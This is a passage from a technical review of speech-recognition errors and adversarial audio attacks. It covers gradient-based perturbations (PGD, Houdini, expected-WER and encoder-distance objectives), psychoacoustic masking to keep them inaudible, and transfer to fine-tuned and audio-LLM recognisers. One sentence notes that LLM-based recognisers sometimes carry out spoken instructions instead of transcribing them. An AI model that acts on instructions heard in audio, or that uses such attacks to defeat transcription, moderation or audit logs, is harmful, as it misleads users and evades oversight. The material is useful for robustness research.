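The better model made about a third as many vowel and consonant errors as the other model, but nearly as many errors on foreign terms, which made up more than half of its substitutions. The two models differ in design and training, so the table does not show what caused the improvement. It does suggest that names and borrowed words will make up a growing share of the remaining errors. In the same study, confused vowels harmed the translation more than any other type of substitution, while substitutions between words that sound nothing alike had no significant effect.

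Whispering provides another test, because it removes voicing altogether. Mansoor and colleagues used recordings of 107 people reading the same passage normally and in a whisper. Services from Google, OpenAI, Meta and ElevenLabs had a whispered WER of 1% to 2%, less than one percentage point above their rate for normal speech. Zoom's service reached 25.0%, almost entirely because it left words out. The passage is well known, which may have helped the models fill in unclear words. But the services that did well on it also had a WER of only 5% to 11% on 16 whispered messages that the team wrote. Some services can therefore now transcribe speech fairly accurately without voicing, provided that the words form ordinary sentences.

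Recognisers that use an LLM as the decoder also make different kinds of errors. *Phoneme-Guided Initialization for LLM-based Speech Recognition* (2026) describes fluent words that sound nothing like what the speaker said. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists further types: translating the speech instead of transcribing it, carrying out a spoken instruction instead of writing it down, repeating text that nobody said, and dropping long stretches of speech. A reader can often guess that "request" should have been "requests", but can't tell from a fluent sentence alone that its content is wrong.

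Training on phonemes makes the errors sound more like the correct words again. In the *Phoneme-Guided Initialization* study, homophones made up a larger share of substitutions in all 15 Mandarin and Japanese comparisons when training started from a model that had already learned to turn phonemes into text. *Phoneme-First Prediction for LLM-Based Speech Recognition* (2026) has the model output phonemes before the text. On clean audiobooks, this cut WER by 29% and the phoneme error rate by almost half. On harder recordings, WER rose slightly while the phoneme error rate fell, so the transcripts contained a few more wrong words, but those words sounded more like the right ones.

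### Many ways to ask for the same thing

A system can receive a perfect transcript and still fail if it cannot interpret the words. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied which words people spontaneously choose for things in five areas of computer use. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same word was below 0.20. If a system accepts only its designer's favourite word, a new user's first attempt will therefore fail at least 80% of the time. Furnas and colleagues put the failure rate at 80% to 90% in many common situations.

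Their subjects chose words without training, but people adapt. Brennan (1996) found in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* that wording varies widely between conversations but little within one, because the partners settle on shared terms. People often adopt a computer's terms too, so an assistant that answers "The kitchen lamp is off" may lead its user to say "lamp" next time.

People can also learn unfamiliar commands. In *Natural command names and initial learning*, beginners spent two hours learning simple text editors. Naming the commands with words that other beginners had chosen spontaneously made little difference to their performance, but giving different names to operations with different syntax helped greatly. The Furnas result therefore applies mainly to first attempts and rarely used functions, which still make up much of what people ask of a voice assistant.

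Systems differ in how they handle unexpected wording. The oldest approach is a fixed grammar, which lists the sentences the system accepts. One might allow "turn on" or "turn off", then "the", then the name of a light, so the system would accept "turn off the kitchen light" but not "kill the kitchen light". If the grammar also restricts the recogniser, the software picks the permitted sentence that best fits the sound, even if it fits badly, which can be worse than a refusal. Such restrictions can help within a narrow task. In the air-travel experiment by Wang, Acero and Chelba, steering the recogniser towards typical requests lowered task errors while raising WER.

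A trained intent classifier learns from examples of each intent and gives every intent a score z. A common formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(intent k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

"Kill the kitchen light" will probably score highest for switching off a light if the training examples included similar phrases. Because the probabilities of the listed intents always add up to 1, the system will still choose one of them for a request it cannot carry out, unless the designer adds an "other" category or rejects low probabilities. "Don't turn off the kitchen light" is also risky because it shares nearly all its words with the opposite command.

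An LLM can handle wording that nobody listed in advance, including hints such as "it's far too bright in here". Exact details remain a weak point. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026) cites a test in which misheard values caused failures even though the reasoning was otherwise correct. For example, an agent can understand that a customer wants to cancel an order and still fail because it has the wrong order number.

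*τ-Voice* (2026) measured how often such agents complete tasks for simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telephone company. The best agent completed 51% of tasks with clean audio and 38% with realistic noise, accents and turn-taking. The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) reports that completion rates over 278 tasks ranged across providers from 31% to 51% in clean conditions and from 26% to 38% in realistic ones. A typical failure starts when the agent mishears the customer's name and cannot verify the account.

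However, in a review of 91 failed conversations, *τ-Voice* attributed 79% to 90% of the failures to the agent's behaviour rather than to mishearing. Even with clean audio, about half the tasks failed. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) cites a test in which added noise only modestly changed how agents used software tools. These tasks involve company policies and several steps, so the percentages are weak evidence about simple requests such as switching off a light, and agents released since March 2026 may do better.

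### Accents, hesitations and corrections

People also pronounce the same words differently, which affects error rates for individuals as well as the group averages discussed earlier. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, Wormald and Harrington (2026) tested CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper designed to transcribe hesitations, on conversations with 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester in England. The average WER was 9.88%, but individual rates ranged from 3.06% to 32.39%, although every speaker wore a microphone in a quiet room. Wormald and Harrington made the reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's own output, which may have slightly lowered its measured WER.

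They attribute much of one Bradford speaker's WER of over 14% to his accent. He shortened "the" almost to nothing, as in "sit in the park", and pronounced some vowels as a single steady sound where standard English has a glide. They attribute the highest error rate to a combination of habits. That speaker talked quickly with little movement of the mouth, kept his tongue far forward, and often broke off mid-word. The speaker with the lowest rate was nearly as fast (5.7 syllables a second, against 6.0) but articulated clearly. No single measure predicted the error rate across all 13 men, and with so few speakers the explanations are informed judgements rather than statistical findings.

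The type of hesitation affected accuracy more than the number of hesitations. CrisperWhisper transcribed 93% of "uh" and "um" correctly, but only 73% to 78% of broken-off or repeated phrases and 30% to 56% of broken-off or repeated words. This agrees with what Goldwater and colleagues found in much older systems. A broken-off word is harder to recognise than a familiar sound like "um" because it could be the start of several words.

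Self-corrections are difficult even when the recogniser gets every word right. In "Set a timer for fifteen, no, fifty minutes", the system has to discard one of the two numbers. Some dictation services offer a clean-up mode that removes repetitions and phrases the speaker has corrected. Mansoor and colleagues scored Gemini with and without this mode on messages read in a quiet room, using two references: the message the speaker meant to send and everything the speaker said.

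| Gemini setting | WER against the intended message | WER against the words spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| Clean-up | 3.9% | 4.6% |

The clean-up mode is clearly better for dictating an email, but it is no better, and perhaps slightly worse, as a record of what the speaker said. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) also reports that all five recognisers it tested had lower error rates on spontaneous speech when they kept hesitations than when they omitted them.

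An agent that acts during live speech may also start on a request before the speaker corrects it. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tests this with recordings of people who abandon one request for another, change a detail mid-sentence, or fall silent before they have finished. The timing is hard to get right. In the *τ-Voice* results, the agent that completed the most tasks also interrupted the customer most often.

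An ordinary recogniser cannot use a correction that comes in a separate sentence. If it writes "Morgan" and the user answers "No, Megan", it transcribes the reply as new text. Jiang and colleagues propose a system that first classifies each reply as a confirmation, new text or a correction. If the reply is a correction, the system then finds the affected words, works out the change and makes it.

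### Why short commands are fragile

If each word has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a command of n words has a probability of 1 − 0.95ⁿ of containing at least one error. Even with a WER that sounds this low, 26% of six-word commands would contain an error, compared with 14% of three-word commands and 5% of one-word commands.

Some errors are harmless. In "please turn off the hall light", the system could miss "please" and "the" without harm. If only "off", "hall" and "light" are essential, the chance of a harmful error falls to 14%.

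Independence is also a poor assumption, because errors come in clusters. Noise covers several words at once, some speakers are hard to recognise throughout, and one wrong word can cause the decoder to get the next one wrong. Suppose that one command in ten comes from a very noisy room where half the words are wrong, and that the rest are perfect. The WER is still 5%, but only about 10% of six-word commands contain an error. Mansoor and colleagues found such clustering in whispered messages. Four recognisers had a WER of 30% to 47%, but only five or six of the 16 messages had at least half as many errors as words, and some of those were almost entirely lost. The independence assumption behind the 26% figure therefore probably overstates how many commands fail and understates how many errors the failed ones contain.

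The calculation also makes short commands look safer than long ones, because it holds the error rate per word constant. In practice, a short command gives the decoder less context. "Off" on its own could be "of", and only further words would show which was meant. The first word of a turn is harder to recognise than average, and it makes up half of a two-word command. Short words are also more error-prone. A long request tends to repeat information, as in "it's dark, so turn the lamp on", whereas "lamp on" has no redundancy.

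Losing the end of a command can be as bad as mishearing it. Two AssemblyAI models each cut at least the last three words from four of the 16 whispered messages. A cut like that would reduce "Turn the heating in the bedroom off" to "turn the heating in", which leaves out both the room and the instruction to switch the heating off.

### Choosing command words

A designer can reduce these risks by choosing words that stay distinct when the sound is poor. Miller and Nicely proposed a simple check:

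1. Find out which properties of speech the channel loses.
2. Treat phonemes that differ only in those properties as the same, and pick one to stand for each group.
3. Rewrite every command with the substitutes.
4. Look for commands that have become identical, and change one of them.

When everything above 1,000 Hz is removed, for example, place and duration are lost, and listeners can distinguish only five groups among the 16 consonants. "T" can stand for "p", "t" and "k", "d" for "b", "d" and "g", and "n" for "m" and "n". If two lamps in a house are named "Ben" and "den", both names then sound like "den". The researchers tested this informally by reading whole passages aloud with the substitutions. Over a good connection, the speaker seemed to them to have a speech defect, but with the high frequencies filtered out, the altered speech sounded the same to them as normal speech.

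Since recognisers can confuse sounds that people tell apart, a designer should also test the commands, with added noise, on the recogniser that will be used. Good command words have different vowels and several different consonants. "Lock" and "unlock" are a poor pair because they differ only by a short syllable at the start. "Lock" and "open" are a better pair because they have no sound in common.

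Limiting commands to distinct words conflicts with the finding that people rarely pick the same word. To understand users who say "shut", "secure" or "bolt", the system has to accept more words, and it could mistake another command for any word it adds. A light can respond to almost any wording, because a mistake does little harm. For a door, where a mistake could matter more, a designer might accept fewer phrases and ask for confirmation, especially as attackers can also exploit predictable confusions.

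### Lists of expected words

Many recognisers accept a list of words to expect, such as the names in a user's contacts, and raise the score of any transcript that contains them. This particularly helps with names, because they are rare in training text. Mansoor and colleagues ran Deepgram's service without such a list, and it transcribed 81.4% of name words correctly, compared with 91.1% of other words.

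Suppose that, in the earlier example, such a list multiplies the prior of "fifteen" by a factor b. When somebody says "fifteen", its score becomes 0.6 × 0.2 × b, which exceeds the 0.20 for "fifty" if b is above 1.67. When somebody says "fifty", and the sound favours the right word by the same margin, 0.6 to 0.4, "fifteen" scores 0.4 × 0.2 × b against 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for "fifty". The system then wrongly chooses "fifteen" if b is above 3.75. A factor between 1.67 and 3.75 therefore gets both requests right, while a smaller one leaves the first error uncorrected and a larger one causes "fifty" to be transcribed as "fifteen".

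Real systems cannot tune the factor for every pair of words, and a longer list has more words that can wrongly replace one the user said. If "Megan" is in the contacts and "Morgan" is not, a message about Morgan may name Megan instead.

Language settings are a broader form of the same expectation, and they can have a large effect. Mansoor and colleagues made 100 recordings by joining clips in English and another language. With only English selected, the services from Google and Deepgram and the team's own installation of Whisper lost the non-English part in 86% to 99% of the recordings. With both languages selected, they lost it in 33% to 46%. In six other systems, the setting worked more like a preference, and the non-English part was lost in 7% to 38% of recordings even with only English selected.

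## How an attacker can optimise audio to raise the error rate

The errors described so far happen by accident. An attacker searches for a perturbation that makes a recogniser fail as badly as possible while staying faint. In symbols, the attacker wants the δ that

maximises WER(M(x + δ), y), subject to size(δ) ≤ ε.

Here x is the recording, δ is the perturbation, ε is the largest size allowed for δ, y is the reference transcript, and M(x + δ) is the recogniser M's transcript of the perturbed recording. Some researchers, including Xie and colleagues, replace y with M(x), the recogniser's transcript of the clean audio. The error rate then counts only the changes that the perturbation causes, and nobody has to transcribe the recording by hand.

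### Why word error rate gives no direction

An attacker with white-box access normally follows a gradient, which gives the direction to change each audio sample to increase a chosen quantity. WER has no useful gradient, because the decoder picks whole words and the scoring then counts the errors.

Suppose a recogniser gives "off" a probability of 0.90 and "of" 0.10 in "turn off the hall light". A slight change to the audio makes the figures 0.88 and 0.12. This brings the attacker closer to causing an error, but the transcript is the same. WER stays at zero until "of" becomes more probable than "off", and then jumps to 20%. The gradient of WER is therefore zero wherever WER is constant and undefined at the jumps.

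An attacker can search without a gradient by trying random changes to the audio and keeping those that raise WER. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) includes one such method in its comparison of attacks. But a short command has about 20,000 samples, and most small changes to them leave WER unchanged, so random search wastes most of its attempts.

Most attacks therefore increase a surrogate loss, a smooth function that tends to rise with WER. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) point out in *Houdini* that no known guarantee ties CTC loss to WER as closely as theory ties the usual classification surrogates to accuracy, so an attacker can at best expect a strong correlation.

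### Raising the training loss

The simplest surrogate is the loss that developers lower in training: CTC loss for recognisers such as wav2vec 2.0, and cross-entropy for Whisper. The attacker leaves the model's parameters alone and changes the audio to raise the loss. The standard method is projected gradient ascent, which papers usually call PGD, for projected gradient descent. It starts from x₀ = x and repeats

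xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ).

- xₜ is the perturbed waveform after t steps.
- L(xₜ, y) is the loss for the correct transcript y.
- ∇ₓL is the gradient, one number per sample, giving how fast the loss rises as that sample increases.
- sign keeps only the direction, +1 or −1.
- α is the step size.
- Π is the projection, which moves any sample that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to that limit.

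If a sample starts at 1,200, ε is 50 and α is 10, then five upward steps take it to 1,250. Further upward steps leave it there.

A first-order approximation shows why the method uses the sign of each gradient. For a small perturbation, the loss rises by about Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for sample i. If no δᵢ can exceed ε in size, this sum reaches its maximum, ε Σ |gᵢ|, when every sample moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient. Random noise of the same size moves about half the samples the wrong way, so most of its effect cancels out. If all n gradients were equally large, the optimised perturbation would raise the loss by √n times the typical effect of random noise, or about 140 times for 20,000 samples. Real gradients are unequal and the approximation fails for larger changes, so the true advantage is smaller but still clear.

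The gradient has to pass through the spectrogram to reach the waveform. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) works out the derivative of each stage: windowing, Fourier transform, magnitude and logarithm. The derivative of the logarithm is 1 divided by the energy, so the same added energy changes the recogniser's input more in a quiet frequency band than in a loud one.

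### Houdini

Attacks on image classifiers often use a margin, the gap between the score of the right class and the score of the best wrong one. Nafez and colleagues note that this margin is undefined for transcripts, which vary in length and do not form a fixed list of classes. Houdini, the surrogate that Cisse and colleagues proposed, restores a margin by comparing the correct transcript y with one chosen alternative ŷ:

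Houdini = P(g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ) < γ) · WER(ŷ, y).

Here g is the network's score for a transcript, and γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The first factor is a smooth measure of how far the network prefers the alternative. The second is the error the attacker would gain if the network produced it. If the alternative has a WER of 60%, the surrogate takes these values:

| Score of the correct transcript | First factor | Houdini |
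|---|---|---|
| 2 above the alternative | 0.02 | 1.4% |
| Equal | 0.50 | 30% |
| 2 below the alternative | 0.98 | 59% |

Houdini never exceeds the alternative's WER, and it approaches that value as the alternative pulls ahead. CTC loss has no such link to the metric. If d is the difference between the two scores, the gradient is

(1/√(2π)) · e^(−d²/2) · WER(ŷ, y) · (∇ₓg(x, ŷ) − ∇ₓg(x, y)).

The last bracket raises the alternative transcript's score and lowers the correct transcript's. The factor in front of it is positive, so it changes the size of the step but not its direction. An update that keeps only the gradient's signs discards this factor, including the WER. The WER can then affect the attack only through the choice of ŷ, and the attack differs from raising CTC loss only in that it also raises the score of a particular wrong transcript.

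That pull seems to help. At the smallest limit Cisse and colleagues tested, Houdini produced 2.3 times the WER that CTC loss did. They used "Forty Two" as the alternative for every recording, regardless of the sentence, and the published example of a perturbed transcript is a garbled version of the original that doesn't resemble "forty two". The result is good evidence that the choice of surrogate matters, but weaker evidence that the WER term in the formula was the reason.

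### Expected word error rate

A recogniser gives some probability to many transcripts, not only the one it outputs. Weighting each candidate's WER by its probability gives the expected WER,

E = Σᵢ P(yᵢ | x + δ) · WER(yᵢ, y),

which changes smoothly because the probabilities do. Take three candidates with WERs of 0%, 20% and 60%. On the clean audio their probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the expected WER is 0 + 4 + 6 = 10%. A perturbation changes the probabilities to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the expected WER becomes 0 + 6 + 30 = 36%. The most probable transcript used to be perfect and now has a WER of 60%.

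The training loss depends only on the probability of the correct transcript, which fell from 0.7 to 0.2. A different perturbation might change the probabilities to 0.2, 0.75 and 0.05. The training loss would be the same, but the expected WER would be only 18%, because most of the probability would go to the nearly correct candidate.

The expected WER avoids this because its gradient pushes each candidate's log probability with a weight of P · (WER − E), where P is the candidate's probability and E is the expected WER. Candidates with a higher WER than average therefore become more likely, and those with a lower WER become less likely.

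| Candidate's WER | Probability before | Weight before | Probability after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7 | −7.0 | 0.2 | −7.2 |
| 20% | 0.2 | +2.0 | 0.3 | −4.8 |
| 60% | 0.1 | +5.0 | 0.5 | +12.0 |

At first the attack promotes both wrong candidates. Once the average WER reaches 36%, the candidate with a WER of 20% is below the average, so the attack starts to suppress it.

Developers train recognisers to minimise the same quantity, the expected number of word errors. Prabhavalkar, Sainath and colleagues (2017) did this in *Minimum Word Error Rate Training for Attention-based Sequence-to-Sequence Models* and cut WER by up to 8.2% in relative terms. Summing over every possible transcript is infeasible, so they took the best few from a beam search and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. Using four candidates worked about as well as using more. They also had to add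 ordinary cross-entropy to the loss to keep training stable.

An attacker can reverse the sign of the training objective to raise the expected WER, but the short list of candidates limits an attack more than it limits training. On clean audio, a beam search usually returns near copies of the right transcript. If the worst of them has a WER of 20%, the expected WER over that list cannot exceed 20%, and its gradient gives no information about far worse transcripts outside the list. The attacker also has to rerun the beam search as the audio changes, which slows every step.

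### Moving the encoder's output

The fourth surrogate does not involve a transcript. The attacker pushes the encoder's vectors for the perturbed audio as far as possible from those for the clean audio:

maximise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖², subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample,

where E is now the encoder. The decoder then has to write a transcript from vectors that no longer match the speech.

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) used this objective on Qwen2-Audio in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*. With this objective, the attacker doesn't have to calculate gradients through the LLM, which makes up most of the model. The encoder's output for one clip contained 750 × 1,280 numbers, and the search could have raised the total distance by changing only a few of them. To spread the change across more of the output, the researchers hid a random half of the numbers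 at every step.

A single noise signal optimised on 100 clips produced an average WER of 0.55 on 2,000 other clips under the looser of two amplitude limits, compared with 0.21 for random noise of similar size. Under the tighter limit, the averages were 0.28 and 0.21, a gap barely larger than chance would explain given how widely the rates varied between clips. Some of the 0.21 may reflect formatting, because the reference was the model's own answer to the clean audio, and the model sometimes added a phrase such as "The transcript is:" to its answer for either the clean or the noisy audio but not both.

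Distance in the encoder is a less direct target than the other surrogates, since the decoder may ignore some of the changes. But when Nafez and colleagues compared perturbed Polish recordings, those whose vectors had moved further also tended to have a higher CER.

### When a higher loss does not bring more errors

The loss can rise a lot without changing any word in the transcript. Suppose that for each of the five words in "turn off the hall light", the recogniser chooses between the correct word and one alternative, and picks the more probable.

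| Probabilities of the correct words | Total cross-entropy | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for all five | 2.55 | 0 |
| 0.99 for four, 0.1 for "off" | 2.34 | 1 |

The first perturbation causes no errors despite having the higher loss, while the second produces a WER of 20%. Gradient ascent can also raise the loss without adding errors, by further lowering the probability of a word that the system already gets wrong. For example, lowering that probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 4.6 to the loss.

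Cross-entropy can also understate the damage because it leaves out the further errors that one wrong word can cause in the rest of the transcript.

Even a surrogate built from word errors can diverge from WER. Prabhavalkar and colleagues estimated the expected number of errors from transcripts drawn at random from the model. Training halved this estimate, but the WER of the transcripts chosen by beam search got worse. They suspect that the random draws included improbable transcripts that a beam search never considers. An attacker could similarly raise the error rate of transcripts that the recogniser would not have output anyway.

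Gradient ascent may also fail to find the most damaging perturbation. Xie and colleagues trained a generator that receives only the start of an utterance, predicts the likely continuation with an LLM and then emits a perturbation for the next three seconds. With no processing delay, it produced a higher WER than gradient ascent did with the complete recording, under the same 20 dB limit. They attribute this to the predicted words. But an attacker with the whole recording could in principle have chosen the same perturbation, so gradient ascent must have missed better solutions. A WER obtained by gradient ascent is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

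Running an attack for more steps does not always raise the error rate further. Nafez and colleagues compared a plain 1,000-step attack with a 50-step attack that carries over some of its previous direction (momentum) and shortens its steps when the loss stops rising. They built both attacks on public models and tested them on hardened versions. The shorter attack did more damage to all three Polish recognisers, while the longer one did more to two of the three Portuguese ones. An easy precaution is to transcribe the audio during the search and keep the version with the highest WER, which may not be the last version or the one with the highest loss.

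### What the metric rewards

An attacker who succeeds in maximising WER gets a particular kind of failure. Every reference word is either right, substituted or deleted, so substitutions and deletions on their own can raise WER to 100% at most. The earlier formula for accuracy, 1 − WER = (H − I)/N, where H is the number of correct words, rearranges to

WER = 1 + (I − H) / N.

The word error rate exceeds 100% exactly when the transcript contains more inserted words than correct ones. An empty transcript scores exactly 100%. Once no word is correct, the attacker can raise the rate further only by making the system insert more words.

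Recognisers add words in different ways. Nafez and colleagues describe two failures in Whisper, whose decoder continues from its own output. It can repeat the same text in a loop, or it can stop following the audio and produce fluent sentences from language patterns it has learned. Their attack raised the WER of one Whisper model to 164.2% on Arabic, so for every 100 words spoken, there were about 64 more inserted words than correct ones.

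CTC models have no such feedback, and the number of encoder vectors limits the length of their output. At 50 vectors a second, a model could write at most 25 one-letter words a second, which is still many times the rate of normal speech. The highest average in the study, 171.0%, came from a CTC model on Portuguese. These models mostly add words by splitting existing ones. In one three-word Polish phrase, "zbiory" became "z biory" and "obfite" became "o bfte". The phrase has a WER of 167%, but only about a third of its characters are wrong.

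An attacker can also raise WER by spreading small errors across many words, because a word with one wrong letter counts the same as a wholly different word. At the largest limit Cisse and colleagues tested, raising CTC loss gave a WER of 68% but a CER of only 9.3%. A reader could probably still follow much of the transcript. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) dismisses untargeted attacks as less interesting because they often only introduce spelling errors.

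The highest score is therefore often not the most harmful output. Here are four possible transcripts of "turn off the hall light":

| Transcript | WER | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| "the", twenty times | 380% | No valid command; the fault is obvious |
| Nothing | 100% | The user repeats the request |
| "play some jazz music now" | 100% | A wrong action that the user hears at once |
| "turn on the hall light" | 20% | The opposite of the request |

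For a device that acts on commands, the more harmful a failure is, the lower its WER tends to be. The same can be true of written records. In an example from Nafez and colleagues, Whisper turned a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late into a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching. The output is shorter than the original and shares no words with it, so its WER is 100%. An empty transcript would score the same, but this failure is much harder to notice.

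WER is a better measure of an attack's success when the attacker wants to make the transcript unusable. Nafez and colleagues mention evading transcription, content moderation, keyword search and audit logs. Even then, a single misspelled name can defeat a keyword search while barely changing the rate. A reader would learn much more about an attack from separate counts of substitutions, deletions and insertions than from its total WER.

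### Limiting the size of the perturbation

All of these methods need a definition of the perturbation's size, and the choice affects what the attacker can do and what a listener hears. The simplest is a cap on amplitude, |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample, which suits the projection step. Sadasivan and colleagues set the cap at 1% or 10% of the largest value the audio format allows. A fixed cap doesn't adjust to the volume of the speech, so a perturbation that is faint beside loud speech can be prominent beside quiet speech.

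An SNR limit adapts to the volume. Nafez and colleagues required at least 27 dB and converted this into a cap for each recording:

ε = √( P(x) / 10^(27/10) ),

where P(x) is the average of the squared samples. Since 10^2.7 is about 501, ε is about 1/22 of the speech's typical (root-mean-square) amplitude. If no sample exceeds ε, the perturbation's average energy cannot exceed ε², which guarantees the 27 dB.

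The cap is stricter than the SNR limit alone. An attacker bound only by SNR could put all the permitted energy into a hundredth of the samples, at ten times the amplitude, producing a click instead of a hiss. The hiss is still audible. Software that estimates speech quality rated the perturbed Polish recordings 3.0 out of a possible 4.5, and Nafez and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to steady noise in the pauses between words, where no speech covers it. A separate estimate of intelligibility was 0.97 out of 1, so people should have no trouble understanding the speech.

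Psychoacoustic limits are meant to reflect what people can hear. *Dompteur* (2021) lists three effects that attackers exploit. People can't hear a sound below a certain level, which depends on the sound's frequency. A loud sound also hides fainter sounds at nearby frequencies, and faint sounds at the same frequency just before or after it. A perturbation can therefore be fairly strong during a loud vowel but has to be almost absent in a pause.

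Qin and colleagues used the second effect, frequency masking, as follows:

1. They cut the clean speech into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds) and calculated the energy at each frequency.
2. In each window they identified the maskers, which are local peaks that are audible in quiet and louder than anything close to them in frequency.
3. They calculated how far each masker raises the threshold of hearing around it, and combined these into one threshold θ(k) for every frequency k.
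4. They penalised the perturbation for the amount by which its level p(k) exceeds that threshold, averaged over all frequencies:

penalty = average of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0).

If the threshold is 40 dB at one frequency and 20 dB at another, a perturbation of 35 dB at the first adds no penalty, while one of 26 dB at the second is audible despite being quieter and adds 6 dB before averaging. An untargeted attacker would balance the penalty against the main objective by maximising L − α · penalty, where α sets how much audibility matters. Qin and colleagues, who wanted a particular transcript, minimised the equivalent sum. They could not get a large perturbation under the thresholds directly, so they first found a small one with an ordinary amplitude cap, then removed the cap and reshaped the perturbation.

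They tested the result on 80 people recruited online, excluding three who failed control questions, and compared it with an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner that limits only amplitude.

| Listeners' answer | Clean audio | Amplitude limit | Masking limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard background noise | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Judged it identical to the clean recording | 85% | 24% | 76% |

When listeners heard one recording at a time, audio with the masked perturbation did not sound significantly noisier than clean audio. But when listeners had to choose the more natural of two versions, they picked the clean one 66% of the time, against 50% by chance. The perturbation is therefore "imperceptible" only to an unsuspecting listener who hears the recording once and cannot compare it with the original.

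A tight enough amplitude limit can also make the perturbation hard to hear. Cisse and colleagues had about 100 people match a third sample to either the clean or the perturbed recording, and 53.73% of the answers were right, close to chance.

Schönherr and colleagues measured how much a psychoacoustic limit hinders the attacker. They took hearing thresholds from MP3 compression, where they determine which parts of a sound to discard, and allowed the perturbation to exceed them by a set amount. Their attack was targeted, so the WER below is measured against the text the attacker wanted, and a low rate means success. The results are for speech recordings after 500 steps.

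| Allowance above the thresholds | WER against the attacker's text | Average excess over the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2.14% | 10.11 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.07% | 6.53 dB |
| 30 dB | 16.43% | 5.88 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.69% | 4.70 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 3.05 dB |

Moderate limits removed much of the audible noise with little loss of attack success, but the strictest ones stopped most of the attacks. The error rate reached 138% because the recogniser often still transcribed the original words, which count as insertions against the attacker's shorter text. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong transcript, so the same thresholds would probably reduce their success less, though the study did not test this. The thresholds also depend on an assumed playback volume, so a perturbation inaudible at that level may become audible when the listener turns the sound up.

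## How much damage attacks do under realistic limits

An attacker can do the most damage with the recogniser's parameters, the complete recording and direct access to the audio file. Real attackers usually lack at least one of these. The model may be private, the speaker may still be talking, or the sound may have to cross a room.

### Full access, and access to a public parent model

Nafez and colleagues attacked four public recognisers with full access to each, using about four hours of Common Voice recordings in each of three languages. They computed a separate perturbation for every recording and kept the SNR at 27 dB or more. The newest of the four, Whisper Large v3 Turbo, had a WER of 13.4% on clean Polish speech and 128.0% under attack. Its CER rose from 4.3% to 78.8%, so the damage went far beyond misspelled words.

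Many companies take a public model, train it further on their own recordings (fine-tuning) and keep the result private. To imitate this, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about 30 hours of speech per language. They computed the perturbations using only the public models, then tested them on the fine-tuned versions.

| | Public, clean | Public, attacked | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, attacked |
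|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Turbo, Polish | 13.4% | 128.0% | 9.6% | 68.4% |
| Whisper Turbo, Portuguese | 16.9% | 158.6% | 12.6% | 75.8% |
| Whisper Turbo, Arabic | 37.2% | 158.4% | 24.9% | 106.1% |
| Average, four models and three languages | 24.5% | 136.0% | 16.4% | 92.6% |

The perturbations did less damage to the fine-tuned models than to the public models they were built from, but the average WER was still 92.6%, which makes a transcript useless for most purposes. About half the characters (48.3%) were also wrong. When the researchers fine-tuned two of the models on Polish parliamentary speech, increasing the training data from 30 hours to 1,000 lowered the WER under attack by only four or five percentage points, to about 82%. Fine-tuning starts from the public parameters and evidently leaves most of their weaknesses in place.

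Nafez and colleagues call the transferred attack nearly as strong as one with full access to the private model. They ran full-access attacks only on fine-tuned models that they had hardened, so they did not measure the gap for ordinary fine-tuned models. Either way, keeping a model's parameters secret offers little protection if the attacker knows which public model it came from.

Ordinary noise does far less harm than adversarial perturbations. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) reported that Whisper's resistance to random noise does not extend to optimised perturbations, whatever the size of the model. An attacker could also degrade its multilingual versions very easily by making them misidentify the language. In tests by Nafez and colleagues, babble at 15 dB, which has about 16 times the energy of a perturbation at 27 dB, raised the WER of their fine-tuned Whisper Medium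 on Polish only from 9.6% to 12.9%. The transferred perturbations raised it to 86.7%.

### Transfer between unrelated models

Perturbations transfer much less well between models that do not share a parent model. Xie and colleagues trained their perturbation generator against wav2vec 2.0 and tested it on two other recognisers, adding the perturbation to three seconds of each LibriSpeech recording at 20 dB. The WER of HuBERT, which resembles wav2vec 2.0 in design and training, rose from about 2% to 19.05% in the worst case and 11.3% on average over 12 settings. Whisper-small's WER was about 4% on the clean recordings and 4.1% to 4.9% on the perturbed ones.

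Three other attacks failed on Whisper-small, including one trained against HuBERT. Xie and colleagues suggest that this is because Whisper works from a spectrogram while the other two models use the raw waveform, its encoder can draw on clean speech on both sides of the damaged part, and its decoder can fill gaps from its knowledge of language. But none of the four attacks was trained against a model like Whisper, so the result does not rule out a perturbation that works on both kinds of model. The full-access results show that Whisper itself is easy to attack.

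### One sound for every recording

Computing a new perturbation for each recording takes time, and the attacker must have the recording first. A universal perturbation avoids both problems because the attacker computes it once, over many recordings, and reuses it on new ones. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues introduced universal perturbations to speech recognition in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019). They attacked DeepSpeech, an early end-to-end recogniser, by combining small perturbations that each worked on one recording.

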